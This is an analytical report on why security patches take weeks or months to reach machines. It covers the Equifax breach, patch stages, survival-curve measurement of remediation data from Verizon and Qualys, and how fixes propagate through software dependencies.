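# The gap between writing a security fix and getting it deployed

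## From a written fix to a protected machine

A security fix, or patch, changes a program's code to remove a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Each machine running the flawed program stays open to attack until someone installs the corrected version, and several people, often in different organisations, have work to do before that happens. This can take weeks or months, and attackers take advantage of the delay.

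The 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, is a well-documented example. Attackers stole records on at least 145.5 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building web applications. The fix had been public for about two months when the theft began. The flaw was disclosed on 7 March 2017, according to the House Oversight Committee (2018), and US-CERT, a US government warning team, issued a notice the next day. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, says that on 10 March unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on a server behind the web portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. They got in with a ready-made exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. The theft began on 13 May, 67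 days after disclosure. Equifax noticed it on 29 July and took the portal offline the next day.

Equifax had received the US-CERT notice and forwarded it to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the portal never saw it. A network scan a week later also missed the portal. GAO got this explanation from Equifax officials and did not independently check the company's controls. There were other failures besides the missing patch. An expired digital certificate had disabled the inspection of encrypted traffic for about ten months, and unencrypted passwords in one data store let the attackers move from the portal's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones.

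Equifax had three days to install the patch before the first scan, and more than two months before the theft. Patching within two weeks would probably have been too late to stop the first intrusion but in time to block the second, provided the first intruders had left no other way in. Even two weeks would have been quick by ordinary standards. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within that time, and businesses with such a policy may not always follow it.

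### The stages and the dates they leave

Suppose the flaw is in an open-source library, a package of code that other programs build in, and a company runs a commercial product that contains the library. The table lists the stages, with fictional dates, from the first report of the flaw to the check that the fix is in place on a machine. The stages inside the company follow NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the US standards institute's advice to organisations that run software.

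| Stage | Who acts | Timestamp | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A researcher, user or automated tool alerts the library's maintainers | Date of the message, often private | 1 March |
| Diff | A maintainer, outside contributor or AI system writes the change | Date of the proposed change | 4 March |
| Review and merge | Maintainers check the change and accept it into the main code | Merge date in the code repository | 10 March |
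| Fixed release | Maintainers publish a new version of the library | Release date and version number | 15 March |
| Disclosure | Maintainers or a coordinating body announce the vulnerability | Publication date of the advisory or CVE record | 16 March |
| Uptake by a dependent product | The product's vendor builds in the fixed library and ships an update | Release date of the product update | 20 April |
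| Testing | The company's IT staff try the update on spare machines | Entry in an internal change log | 4 May |
| Installation | IT staff or an automatic updater put it on the live machine | Entry in the machine's update log | 5 May |
| Restart | IT staff or the machine's user restart the program or computer | Start time of the running program | 9 May |
| Verification | IT or security staff confirm that the fix has taken effect | Date of the scan or check | 10 May |

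A diff is the change itself, written as lines added and removed. In the example, writing it took three of the 69 days between the report and the restart. An AI system that wrote the same diff in a minute would protect the machine at most three days sooner. If the company restarts its servers only in a monthly maintenance window, the fix might still have to wait for the same window.

The restart should have its own row because a program already in memory usually keeps running the old code after the new files reach the disk. In the example, the update log therefore gives 5 May for a machine that remained vulnerable until 9 May. A machine can also lose its protection after the deployment date, so NIST advises organisations to keep checking after verification. A user may uninstall the patch, an administrator may restore an old version from a backup, and a factory reset can bring the flaw back.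 Some patches are also defective and leave the vulnerability in place.

The measured wait depends on the starting date. The company's patch team would record 19 days, counting from the day the product update arrived. Counting from the library's fixed release gives 55 days for the same machine. Both figures are correct, but the shorter one leaves out the five weeks in which the company could do little because its vendor had not yet shipped an update. An open-source project's merge and release dates are public, but the dates of testing, installation and restart are in a company's internal records, so an outsider must either scan machines over the internet or get data from someone who manages them.

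A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives a publicly known vulnerability a unique number. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out the procedure. An authorised body, which can be the software vendor or the open-source project, first reserves a number, then publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. The number can be reserved well before the record is published, so a study that used the reservation date as the disclosure date would overstate how long defenders had known about the vulnerability.

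The stages also don't always follow the table's order. Someone may announce a vulnerability before a patch is ready, and NIST warns that the patch can then take days, weeks or months to appear. If the vendor has ended support for the product, the patch will never appear.

### What a published fix gives to attackers

Users cannot install a fix until it is published, but the published change also shows attackers where the flaw was. For example, a function might copy a user's name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length, and the fix might add a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who reads that line knows which function to attack on machines without the fix, and roughly how, since a longer name will spill over into neighbouring memory. Attackers may still need skill and time to turn that spill into control of the machine, but they no longer have to find the flaw. Withholding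 the source code only slows them down, because they can compare the old and new program files to find what changed.

As early as 2006, NIST's *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities* warned that attackers reverse-engineer new patches within days or even hours, which makes the period just after a release especially dangerous for organisations that still have to obtain, test and install the patch. For open-source software, the danger can start before the release. In the example above, anyone could read the merged change on 10 March, five days before users had a fixed release to install. Some projects therefore keep security changes private until release day.

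The usual names for vulnerabilities follow from this timing. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists. An n-day is one that is already public but still unpatched on some machines, where n is the number of days since it became known. The Struts flaw was an n-day when the thieves reached Equifax. Writing a fix faster helps most with a zero-day, because each day saved may prevent a day of attacks. The fix for an n-day has already been written, so the remaining delay comes from vendors and users.

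Defenders who cannot patch yet may be able to use a temporary mitigation, which blocks or hinders the attack but leaves the flaw in the code. They can switch off the vulnerable feature, put a firewall rule in front of it or isolate the machine from the rest of the network. CISA advises organisations to use a mitigation when no patch is available and to install the official patch once it is released. Mitigations make exposure harder to measure, since a scan that checks only version numbers will count a well-isolated machine and an unprotected one as equally exposed.

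Most vulnerabilities do not call for the same urgency. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and affected organisations have a clear remedy. A proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that an attack can work, does not count as evidence of use. Neither does scanning for vulnerable machines, so the scan of Equifax on 10 March would not have counted, though the break-in that followed would have. A failed attack does count, even one against a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract intruders. KEV status therefore means that someone has attempted a real attack, but it is little guide to the number of victims.

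US federal agencies must act on the catalogue, and their deadlines have tightened. The rule in force when NIST wrote its guide gave them two weeks to fix newly listed vulnerabilities. In June 2026 CISA (2026) announced a replacement, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, and noted that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. The new directive sets deadlines by four criteria, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is a KEV, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. CyberScoop reported that when a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check for signs that attackers have already got in. The check is needed because attackers may get in by the third day, as they did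 at Equifax, and a patch does not remove them.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this worse for what they call trailing-edge organisations, companies with old software and few security staff. They argue that such companies have so far escaped many attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheaper attacks would remove that protection, and faster exploit development would leave less time to patch. Their forecast is based on the economics of attacking, not on measurements of how quickly exploits now appear. If it came true, the organisations that already take longest to install fixes would lose most.

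### The same diff on three kinds of machine

How long a fix takes to arrive depends heavily on who controls the machine. The simplest case is a hosted service, such as web-based email or payroll software. The operator patches the program on its own servers, which protects every customer at once without their having to install anything. NIST therefore lists moving to hosted software among the ways an organisation can pass on the risk of unpatched flaws. But the customers then depend on the operator's diligence, which they generally cannot observe. Equifax's dispute portal was a hosted service in this sense. Equifax could have closed the hole for everyone whose records lay behind it by applying one patch, but it did not apply it.

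A self-updating browser runs on millions of machines that its maker does not own, but it downloads and installs fixes without waiting for an IT department to approve each copy. This largely removes testing by the user's organisation, along with the risk that a notice goes to the wrong mailing list. The browser must still restart before the fix takes effect, so someone who leaves the same window open for three weeks may run the old code all that time, even with the new version on the disk. The number of downloads therefore overstates the number of protected users, at least in the first days. Updates also arrive late on laptops that stay switched off and in companies that block automatic updates.

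Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, a hospital device that delivers drugs at a controlled rate, allows only its own technicians to change the software. The maker must first test the patched version and may need to have it certified. NIST describes this arrangement for equipment that affects human safety in highly regulated sectors, and adds that customers who install an update themselves may void the warranty and lose future support. Technicians must then visit the pumps. If a hospital group owns 400 and one technician can service ten a day, the work takes 40 working days, or eight weeks. An attacker may have been able to read the diff since the day it was merged, but the hospital can't use it to fix the pumps itself. It can isolate them on a separate network until the technician arrives.

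Suppose an AI system writes a correct diff for each of these three products on the same morning. An AI patching benchmark that tests only the code would give all three diffs the same credit, even though they would protect machines at different times. The hosted service might be safe by that evening and most of the browsers within days, but some of the pumps would still be vulnerable months later because the technician had not yet updated them.

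## Measuring how quickly organisations install fixes

Published measurements of patching speed disagree widely. For KEVs alone, the median ranges from 9 days, in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, to 174 days, in the 2023 data behind Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. These figures may both be correct, because analysts start timing from different events, count different things and define "fixed" differently. These choices can change the result more than the organisations' behaviour does.

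### Choosing the clock, the unit and the finishing line

Installation time can be measured from the fixed release, from disclosure, from the day CISA lists the flaw as a KEV, or from when a scanner first finds the flaw on the organisation's machines. Starting at first detection isolates the organisation's own response, but it makes organisations that scan rarely look faster than they are. If a monthly scan finds a flaw 30 days after the fixed release and staff install the fix 5 days later, the recorded lag is 5 days, not 35. CISA may list a flaw weeks after the fix came out, so some machines are already patched when a measurement based on the KEV listing begins. Qualys records those as patched on day 0. The fixed release is usually the best starting point for judging the value of writing fixes faster, because faster writing cannot shorten the delay that follows it.

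Patching rates can be measured by machine, organisation or vulnerability. Suppose one large company patches all of its 10,000 laptops in a week, while nine small firms with ten machines each patch none. Then 99% of the machines have the fix, but only 10% of the organisations have installed it. The machine count is closer to the number of targets that attackers have lost, but it mostly reflects the habits of a few large companies. Counting organisations is better for finding out how a typical clinic or town council is doing.

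Even within one organisation, "patched" can refer to several dates. Say a company has 100 affected servers and patches the first on day 3, the fiftieth on day 12 and the last on day 80. Day 3 shows only that the company was able to install the fix. Day 12 fairly represents the typical server. Day 80 may matter most for the company's safety, since attackers may need only one way in, as they did at Equifax. But patching every server is a hard standard to meet. If each server independently had a 99% chance of having the fix by a given date, the chance that all 100 had it would be about 37% (0.99^100).

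### Drawing a survival curve

A survival curve plots the share of cases still unpatched against the number of days since counting began. Unlike an average of completed patches, it includes cases that were never patched. Voicu and Fouque, who explain the method for the software company Elastic, point out that ordinary averages often exclude the flaws left open longest, which are the ones that should worry defenders most.

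Suppose researchers watch ten organisations for 90 days. Four patch, on days 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the other six are still unpatched when the study ends. Statisticians call those six cases censored, because the researchers know only that each takes more than 90 days to patch. The median for the four that patched is 15 days, but the median for all ten is over 90 days, since fewer than half had patched by then. A manager who saw only the 15-day figure might think that half of all organisations patch in about two weeks, when only two of the ten did.

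The usual way to draw the curve is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It works forward through the days on which at least one organisation patches:

1. Count the organisations that are still unpatched and under observation just before that day. Call this number n.
2. Count how many of them patch that day. Call this d.
3. Work out the share that remains unpatched after the day, which is 1 − d/n.
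4. Multiply that share by the height of the curve just before the day.

The height of the curve at time t is S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), where the product runs over every patching day up to t. For the ten organisations, this gives the following values:

| Day | Unpatched just before (n) | Patch that day (d) | Share remaining unpatched | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
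| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |

The curve then stays at 60% until day 90. The median is the day on which the curve first falls to 50%, so all we know from this study is that the median is more than 90 days.

If researchers observe every organisation for the full 90 days, a simple count gives the same curve as the multiplication. The multiplication becomes useful when some organisations drop out early. Suppose one of the six laggards cancels its scanning contract on day 15. It still counts in the rows for days 5 and 10, but then leaves the calculation. Seven organisations remain just before day 20, so on day 20 the curve falls from 80% to 80% × 6/7, or 69%, and on day 40 it falls to 57%. Treating the dropout as unpatched until day 90 would give 60% on day 40, and deleting it from the study would give 56%.

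The method assumes that organisations that drop out would have patched at the same rate as those that stayed. This assumption is wrong if the organisations with the worst backlogs are the ones that stop scanning. Retired machines cause a similar problem because they disappear from the scanner's records without receiving the fix. If an analyst counts them as patched, the curve will fall too fast.

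The area under the curve gives the average time spent unpatched. The four organisations that patched were exposed for a total of 75 days and the other six for at least 540, so the average for all ten is at least 61.5 days. Qualys did this calculation for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers were already using when it became public in 2022. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, which accumulated some 6,200 machine-days of exposure in the first 23 days after disclosure. The 42% of machines still vulnerable by then added 14,600 over the rest of the year, more than twice as much.

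### What Verizon's 43 days describes

Journalists and vendors most often quote figures from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), or DBIR, an annual study that pools records from almost a hundred contributors. This edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEVs in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations. A passage it quotes from the full report suggests that Verizon measured this time from when a scanner detected the flaw.

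The 43-day median almost certainly covers only cases where the organisation finished fixing the flaw. For a median over all cases, about half would have to be fixed, and only 26% were. A Kaplan-Meier curve, which accounts for cases still open when the study ended, could reach 50% with so few fixes if organisations had detected most of the flaws just before the end. But if detections were spread evenly over a year, about 88% of cases would have been observed for at least 43 days. Half of those, or 44% of the total, would have to be fixed for the median to be 43 days, which is far more than 26%. The same reasoning applies to the previous year, when the median was 32 days and 38% of cases were fixed.

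The 43-day median covers only the minority of KEVs that organisations fully fixed during Verizon's study, not the typical KEV. The other 74% includes flaws that an organisation had patched on most of its machines as well as flaws it had not touched, and these carry very different levels of risk.

An earlier Verizon analysis, which WeLiveSecurity summarises, did give a median over all cases. It found 85% of KEVs unremediated at 30 days, 50% at 55 days and 47% at 60. The drop from 55 days to 43 doesn't show that patching has sped up, because the two figures describe different populations. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* misreports the 43-day median as a mean, which could be very different for a distribution with a long tail.

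### The survival curves from Qualys

Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching vulnerabilities, supplied remediation data to Verizon and published a longer analysis of its own. Writing for the company in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi argues that no incremental spending on staff, tools or process can close the gap, and recommends automated "machine-speed" remediation of the kind Qualys offers. Despite this commercial interest, the curves are valuable because they include the unfinished cases and cover four years.

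The analysis uses 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record, which Qualys calls an instance, is one vulnerability on one machine. Each year runs from November to October. The table gives the share of instances still open at each point after CISA listed the vulnerability as a KEV.

| Days since KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
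| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the latest year the curve fell below 50% between day 7 and day 28, or at about day 18 assuming a steady decline between them. The median among closed instances alone was 13 days from KEV listing and 9 days from first detection. Leaving out the open instances makes less difference here than in the ten-organisation example, because organisations eventually closed 91% of the instances.

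That 91% isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 26%, because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a vulnerability as fully remediated only once a company has fixed it on all of them. A company that patches 950 of its 1,000 affected laptops adds 950 closed instances and 50 open ones to Qualys' data, but by Verizon's standard it has not fully remediated the vulnerability. The 37% calculation for 100 servers shows how much the two measures can differ even when nearly every machine has the fix. The samples differ too, since Verizon also used data from other suppliers. One of these was Tenable, another security software vendor, whose *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) groups KEVs by type of product. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated. Tenable does not say how long after disclosure it took that count,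 so it can't be placed on Qualys' curve.

The far end of the 2024–25 curve may be misleading. Qualys describes about 47 million instances as still unresolved after twelve months. But CISA listed some of these flaws as late as October 2025, and Qualys released the analysis in the first half of 2026, so those flaws can't have been open for 364 days. Qualys acknowledges the shorter observation period and expects it to make the tail look slightly better than it is, but it could also make the tail look worse. The number of instances open on day 364, 47.3 million, is almost the same as the number open when observation ended, 47.1 million. In earlier years the day-364 count was well above the final one, because organisations kept closing instances after the first year. Qualys may have carried its censored cases forward as open, which would explain why the two counts nearly match. A Kaplan-Meier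 estimate would have removed those cases on the day observation stopped. Qualys interprets the flat tail as machines that nobody will ever patch, but it may partly reflect how the company counted.

Unequal observation periods also affect the averages. The mean time from detection to closure fell every year, from 79.5 days in 2021–22 to 23.6 in 2024–25, and Qualys concludes that organisations moved faster than ever on the flaws they did fix. But slow repairs in the older groups had years to finish and enter the average. A machine patched after 500 days raises the mean for 2021–22, but a 2024–25 detection that will take as long to fix is still open, so it isn't counted. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

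### Survey answers and scanner records

Survey respondents report much faster fixing than Qualys' data shows. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed about 900 security professionals for its *2026 State of Modern Application & AI Security* (2026). *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports that 9% of respondents said they fix high-severity flaws in live systems within 24 hours and another 74% said it takes one to seven days, for a total of 83% within a week. In Qualys' data for 2024–25, organisations had closed only about 40% of KEV instances a week after first detecting them.

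Miggo Security commissioned the survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *New CSA Report*. Miggo sells a form of mitigation called virtual patching, so it benefits if readers conclude that ordinary patching is too slow. This does not explain the gap with Qualys, though, because Miggo would have little reason to want respondents to exaggerate their speed.

The respondents may not all have been describing repairs. Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2026) splits the 74% into 39% who need one to three days and 35% who need four to seven, but describes this as the time to *identify* critical vulnerabilities in live systems. The question may have been ambiguous, or one of the journalists may have misread it. If it was about finding flaws, the answers don't measure how long the fix then took.

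Even with a clear question, a survey and a scanner would probably give different answers. A security manager who says "about three days" may be thinking of the team's target, the last memorable emergency, or the day the first servers received the patch. The scanner also counts neglected machines, such as a laptop left in a drawer or a server whose owner has left the company. Some managers have no measurements to draw on. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2026 survey by Automox, a patching vendor, in which half of organisations either took five or more days to patch or could not say how long they took. The Alliance's own survey also covered different flaws from Qualys's scans. It asked about application security, which includes a company's own programs, while Qualys counted known exploited flaws in any product its scanner recognises.

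Scanner records cover only organisations that buy the scanner and machines it can reach. Qualys also removed records that users had marked as ignored or disabled, which clears out noise but may also remove flaws that a company had decided not to fix. Outsiders can avoid relying on scanner customers by counting vulnerable systems over the internet. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security-monitoring group, published such a count using 30 months of daily data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. But a daily total doesn't measure how long organisations take to install a fix, because it also falls when someone unplugs a vulnerable server and rises when CISA adds an old flaw to the list.

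The best check on the surveys would be to compare managers' estimates with their own scanner logs for the same flaws. Until someone does that, the scanner records are the better guide to how many machines are exposed, and the survey answers are better used as evidence of how quickly security staff believe they install fixes.

### Did patching get worse?

Verizon and Qualys both found that organisations left a larger share of KEVs open in 2025 than in 2024. A heavier workload could explain this without organisations having become slower or less careful. IT Brew's *By the numbers* gives the median number of KEVs an organisation had to patch as 11 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Organisations fully fixed 38% of KEVs in 2024 and 26% in 2025, which comes to about 4.2 for the median organisation in both years. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for the whole sample to the median organisation,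 but it is consistent with organisations fixing as many flaws as before while more arrived.

Alex Pinto, the lead author of the DBIR, reads it similarly. He told an audience in May 2026 that urging people to patch faster was no longer an argument, because these volumes made it impossible. According to Verizon's report, even at their best, organisations fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. Pinto compares this to the speed of light. The comparison goes too far, because a share that stays stable across thousands of organisations shows what current practice achieves on average, not what is possible, and Abbasi describes a minority that consistently beat the curve.

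Among flaws that organisations finished fixing, Verizon's median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43. In Qualys' data, the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Both can be true if staff patch most machines as promptly as before but take longer to reach the last few, because the typical machine's lag stays the same while fixing all of them takes longer.

How much patching appears to have slowed depends on whether time is counted from KEV listing or from detection. Counting from listing, the share of instances still open on day 7 rose by 8.1 percentage points between 2023–24 and 2024–25. Counting from detection, it rose by only 1.9 points, from 58.3% to 60.2%. Much of the 8.1-point rise was already present on listing day, when 80% of instances were open in 2023–24 and 86% a year later, because organisations had patched a smaller share before CISA's announcement. The number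 patched early actually rose from about 49 million to 63.7 million, but the total number of instances grew by 78%. So a good part of the first-week decline does not come from organisations working more slowly after detecting a flaw.

A single bad year after two years of improvement is also weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison depends on the baseline, since 2023–24 was the best of the four years on Qualys' curve. By day 28, the figure for 2024–25 was almost identical to that for 2022–23 and well below the 44.6% of 2021–22. Qualys warns, however, that 2021–22 was unusual because CISA had only just started the catalogue.

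The mix of flaws may also have changed, and some are much harder to patch than others. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-documented KEVs. The median time to close flaws on laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days, but a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software took 232 days and one in Oracle's WebLogic server took 125. Suppose organisations always fix 90% of laptop flaws and 20% of network flaws within 28 days. If laptop flaws make up 80% of the list one year and 60% the next, the overall rate falls from 76% to 62%, though nobody has slowed down. Qualys doesn't split its four-year curves by type of product, so they can't show how much of the decline came from a change like this. An analyst with the underlying records could find out by drawing a separate curve for each type, or by reweighting one year's flaws to match the other year's mix.

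There is therefore fairly strong evidence that organisations left more known exploited flaws open in 2025 than in 2024, but only weak evidence that they worked more slowly. If an organisation can completely fix only about four KEVs a year, using AI to write correct fixes faster will mostly lengthen its queue, unless the new fixes arrive through automatic updates or replace less urgent work. Verizon's data ends in the autumn of 2025, before what Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* calls the "explosion" in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so the figures do not include any work that research has since added.

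## Tracing a fix through software that depends on other software

When a flaw is in a library, several other projects may have to adopt the library's fix and release new versions before an organisation's IT staff have anything to install. Researchers can use public code repositories to date many of these steps.

### How a fix moves up a chain of dependencies

A program's dependencies are the packages it needs in order to work. Its developers choose the direct dependencies, which bring in further packages called transitive dependencies. Suppose a clinic's booking app uses a web framework, the framework uses a template library to build pages, and the template library uses a text parser. The app's developers chose the framework but may never have heard of the parser, which is three levels down. Vulnerabilities often enter software through transitive dependencies like these. Nachuma, Hossan and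 colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dependency Risks*, examined the latest releases of 635,003 packages on Maven Central, the main public repository for Java libraries. Known vulnerabilities affected 31.39% of them through direct dependencies and 62.89% through transitive ones.

Suppose versions of the parser up to 2.3.4 have a flaw, and its maintainers release the fix as version 2.3.5 on 1 June. Whether a rebuild of the booking app on 2 June includes the fix depends mainly on how the template library's maintainers listed the parser. If they gave a version range, such as "2.3.4 or later, but below 3.0", the build tool can pick the newest version that fits. If they pinned the parser to exactly 2.3.4, the build tool has to use that version. The app may also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the last build, including transitive ones, so that later builds use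 the same versions.

| How the template library gets the parser | Parser in the rebuilt app | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Version range, and the app has no lock file | 2.3.5 | Nothing |
| Version range, but the app has a lock file | 2.3.4 | The app's developers update the lock file and rebuild |
| Pinned version | 2.3.4 | The template library's maintainers release a version that uses 2.3.5 |
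| Version range below 3.0, but only 3.0 has the fix | 2.3.4 | The template library's maintainers adapt their code to 3.0, or the parser's maintainers also fix the 2.x line |
| Copy of the parser's source code | The old code, with no version number | The template library's maintainers copy the fix in by hand and release it |

The delays add up when projects at several levels pin their dependencies. Suppose the template library's maintainers take 20 days to release a version with the fixed parser. The framework pins the template library, and its maintainers take another 30 days to release a version that uses the fix. The clinic's developers then take 15 days to adopt the new framework, so the fix reaches the app after 65 days. If the framework had accepted a range of template-library versions, the app would not have had to wait for the framework's release, and the fix would have arrived after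 35 days.

The clinic's developers do not always have to wait, because most build tools let them override the template library's choice and use parser 2.3.5 directly. But they must know that their software includes the parser, and they take the risk that nobody has tested the template library with the new version.

An override is little help when the fix exists only in a new major version that works differently. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives the example of Commons Lang, a set of Java utilities. Its maintainers published a fix in July 2025, but only for the 3.x line, and programs built on version 2.6 need extensive code changes to use it. Developers downloaded the vulnerable version 2.6 more than 155 million times in the following months. Sonatype runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies.

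Such users need a backport, which is the same fix rewritten for an older version. Linux distributors often backport fixes but keep the old version number and add their own suffix, so a scanner that compares only the main number will report a fixed package as vulnerable. For many old versions, nobody offers a free backport. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than 81,000 package versions that have known CVEs and no longer receive fixes. The count comes from HeroDevs, a company that sells support for such versions.

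Code copied from another project is the hardest to trace because it doesn't appear in any dependency list. A researcher has to search for the flawed code itself, and the maintainers who copied it may get no warning when the original project fixes it.

Java developers who use Maven usually name one version of each library, so adopting a fix leaves a dated change in the project's repository. JavaScript developers who use npm, the main JavaScript package registry, usually specify a range of versions, so a fix can spread without anyone editing the dependency list. This protects users sooner but makes the adoption harder to date.

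Technical lag is the distance between the version of a dependency that a project uses and the newest one available. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) measures it in the applications of the monitoring company's customers. In January 2026 the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 a year earlier, and for Java the median was 492 days. Dependencies were 295 days behind in services deployed less than once a month and 172 days behind in those deployed daily. Each deployment is a chance to pick up new versions, but teams that deploy daily probably also have better automated tests, so the difference may not come from frequency alone. Technical lag gives some idea of how big an upgrade a project will face when an urgent fix arrives. It doesn't measure exposure, since many of the missed releases fix no vulnerability.

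### 832 vulnerabilities followed through Maven

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 CVEs in Java libraries to the projects that depended on them. It found 44,450 pairs of a CVE and a project that used a vulnerable version. The median CVE reached 9 projects and the most widespread reached 4,386. A tenth of the CVEs accounted for 72.1% of the pairs. Two fixes that take the same effort to write could therefore protect vastly different numbers of projects.

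For 593 of the CVEs, the researchers could date every step up to disclosure, which they define as publication in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The fixed release came out before disclosure for about 82% of these. For the other 106, dependent projects knew about the flaw but had no fixed release to adopt, typically for weeks or months. Maintainers had written the fix for 66 of these before disclosure but had not released it. The remaining 40, or 7% of the 593, became public before anyone had written a fix.

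The researchers found a dated adoption for only 1,677 of the 44,450 pairs, or 3.8%. Of these, 1,430 (85.3%) came after disclosure, with a median delay of 88.1 days. Another 222 projects adopted the fixed release before disclosure, and 25 took the fix from a development build before its release. An adoption here is a change in the dependent project's repository. Release and installation came later, so machines stayed vulnerable longer than these figures indicate.

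Many projects could have adopted the fixes earlier but had no particular reason to. Maintainers had fixed 361 of the 832 CVEs silently, without publicly mentioning a vulnerability in the change. To a dependent project, a silent fix looks like any other update. When a silent fix was released before disclosure, 88.3% of the observed adoptions still came after disclosure.

The median lag from fixed release to adoption was 85.6 days, but like Verizon's 43 days, it covers only completed cases. There were 1,677 of these, which Hasan and colleagues do not treat as representative, and about 839 of them had adopted the fix by the median, or 1.9% of all 44,450 pairs. The other 42,773 can't all be counted as still waiting to adopt, since the researchers dropped some because of incomplete records. The overall median would be under a week if all of these pairs adopted within a week, and there would be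 no median if none ever did. The true figure is probably longer than 85.6 days because projects that never update cannot appear among the adoptions, but the data can't confirm this.

The finding that 20.4% of adoptions came within a week also needs care, because the starting date varies. For a project that adopted the fix after disclosure, the delay is measured from disclosure. A project that adopted it three days after disclosure therefore counts as adopting within a week, even if the fixed release had been available for six months.

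The lag consists of the time before anyone proposes the update and the time the proposal then waits for approval. Hasan and colleagues separated the two for 978 adoptions that they could link to a pull request (a proposed code change) or an issue (an entry in the project's task list) requesting the update. In the largest group, with 445 adoptions, someone opened the request a median of 105 days after disclosure and the project adopted the fix the same day. In the next largest, with 242, the request came after 57.5 days and the adoption 6 days later. Faster review would have saved these projects very little time. Exceptions included 30 adoptions where the request came a median of 74 days before disclosure but the project adopted the fix 45 days after disclosure.

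To find out why the requests came so late, the researchers read a sample of 171. Only 12 mentioned the vulnerability, so the researchers concluded that fixes mostly arrive through routine updates. That is likely, though a developer who knew about the flaw might still have written only "update parser to 2.3.5". The other 699 adoptions had no linked request, so it is unknown where their delay arose.

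### Dependabot and faster adoption

GitHub's Dependabot can open update requests automatically. Its security updates propose a new version after someone publishes a vulnerability advisory. Its version updates propose new releases whether or not they fix a vulnerability, but developers must first add a configuration file. Hasan and colleagues checked which of these features each project had in place on the day it adopted the fix.

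| Dependabot on the adoption date | Adoptions | Median lag from fixed release | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | 993 (59.2%) | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 (32.3%) | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 (8.5%) | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Dependabot's version updates could well save time, because they can open a pull request soon after a release, and most of the delay came before the pull request. Of the 742 projects behind the 1,677 adoptions, 78.2% used Dependabot at some point, but projects had version updates configured for only 8.5% of adoptions.

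The 100-day difference is an association, and Dependabot may have caused only part of it. Suppose well-staffed projects adopt fixes in 10 days and neglected ones in 110, with or without a bot. If only the well-staffed projects set up version updates, the medians will look much like those in the table. Hasan and colleagues did not adjust for such differences. GitHub introduced the configuration file only in 2020, so the adoptions with version updates are all fairly recent and may reflect other improvements in how projects handle dependencies. A project with the file may also have adopted a fix that Dependabot did not propose, because developers can set it to watch only some of their dependencies.

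The study's method could hide part of any real effect of version updates. Suppose a project ignores a fix for two years, then sets up version updates and adopts the fix a week later. The study counts this as a two-year lag with version updates, although the project went without them for almost all of that time. Recording the settings on the day of the fixed release would avoid this problem.

A better test would follow the same projects over time. The researchers found 147 that started with security updates and later added version updates. A study could compare their lags before and after the change with those of similar projects that never added version updates, which would remove many of the stable differences between projects. A randomised trial, in which researchers offer to set up version updates for half of a group of volunteers, would be even more convincing.

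### Fixes in npm

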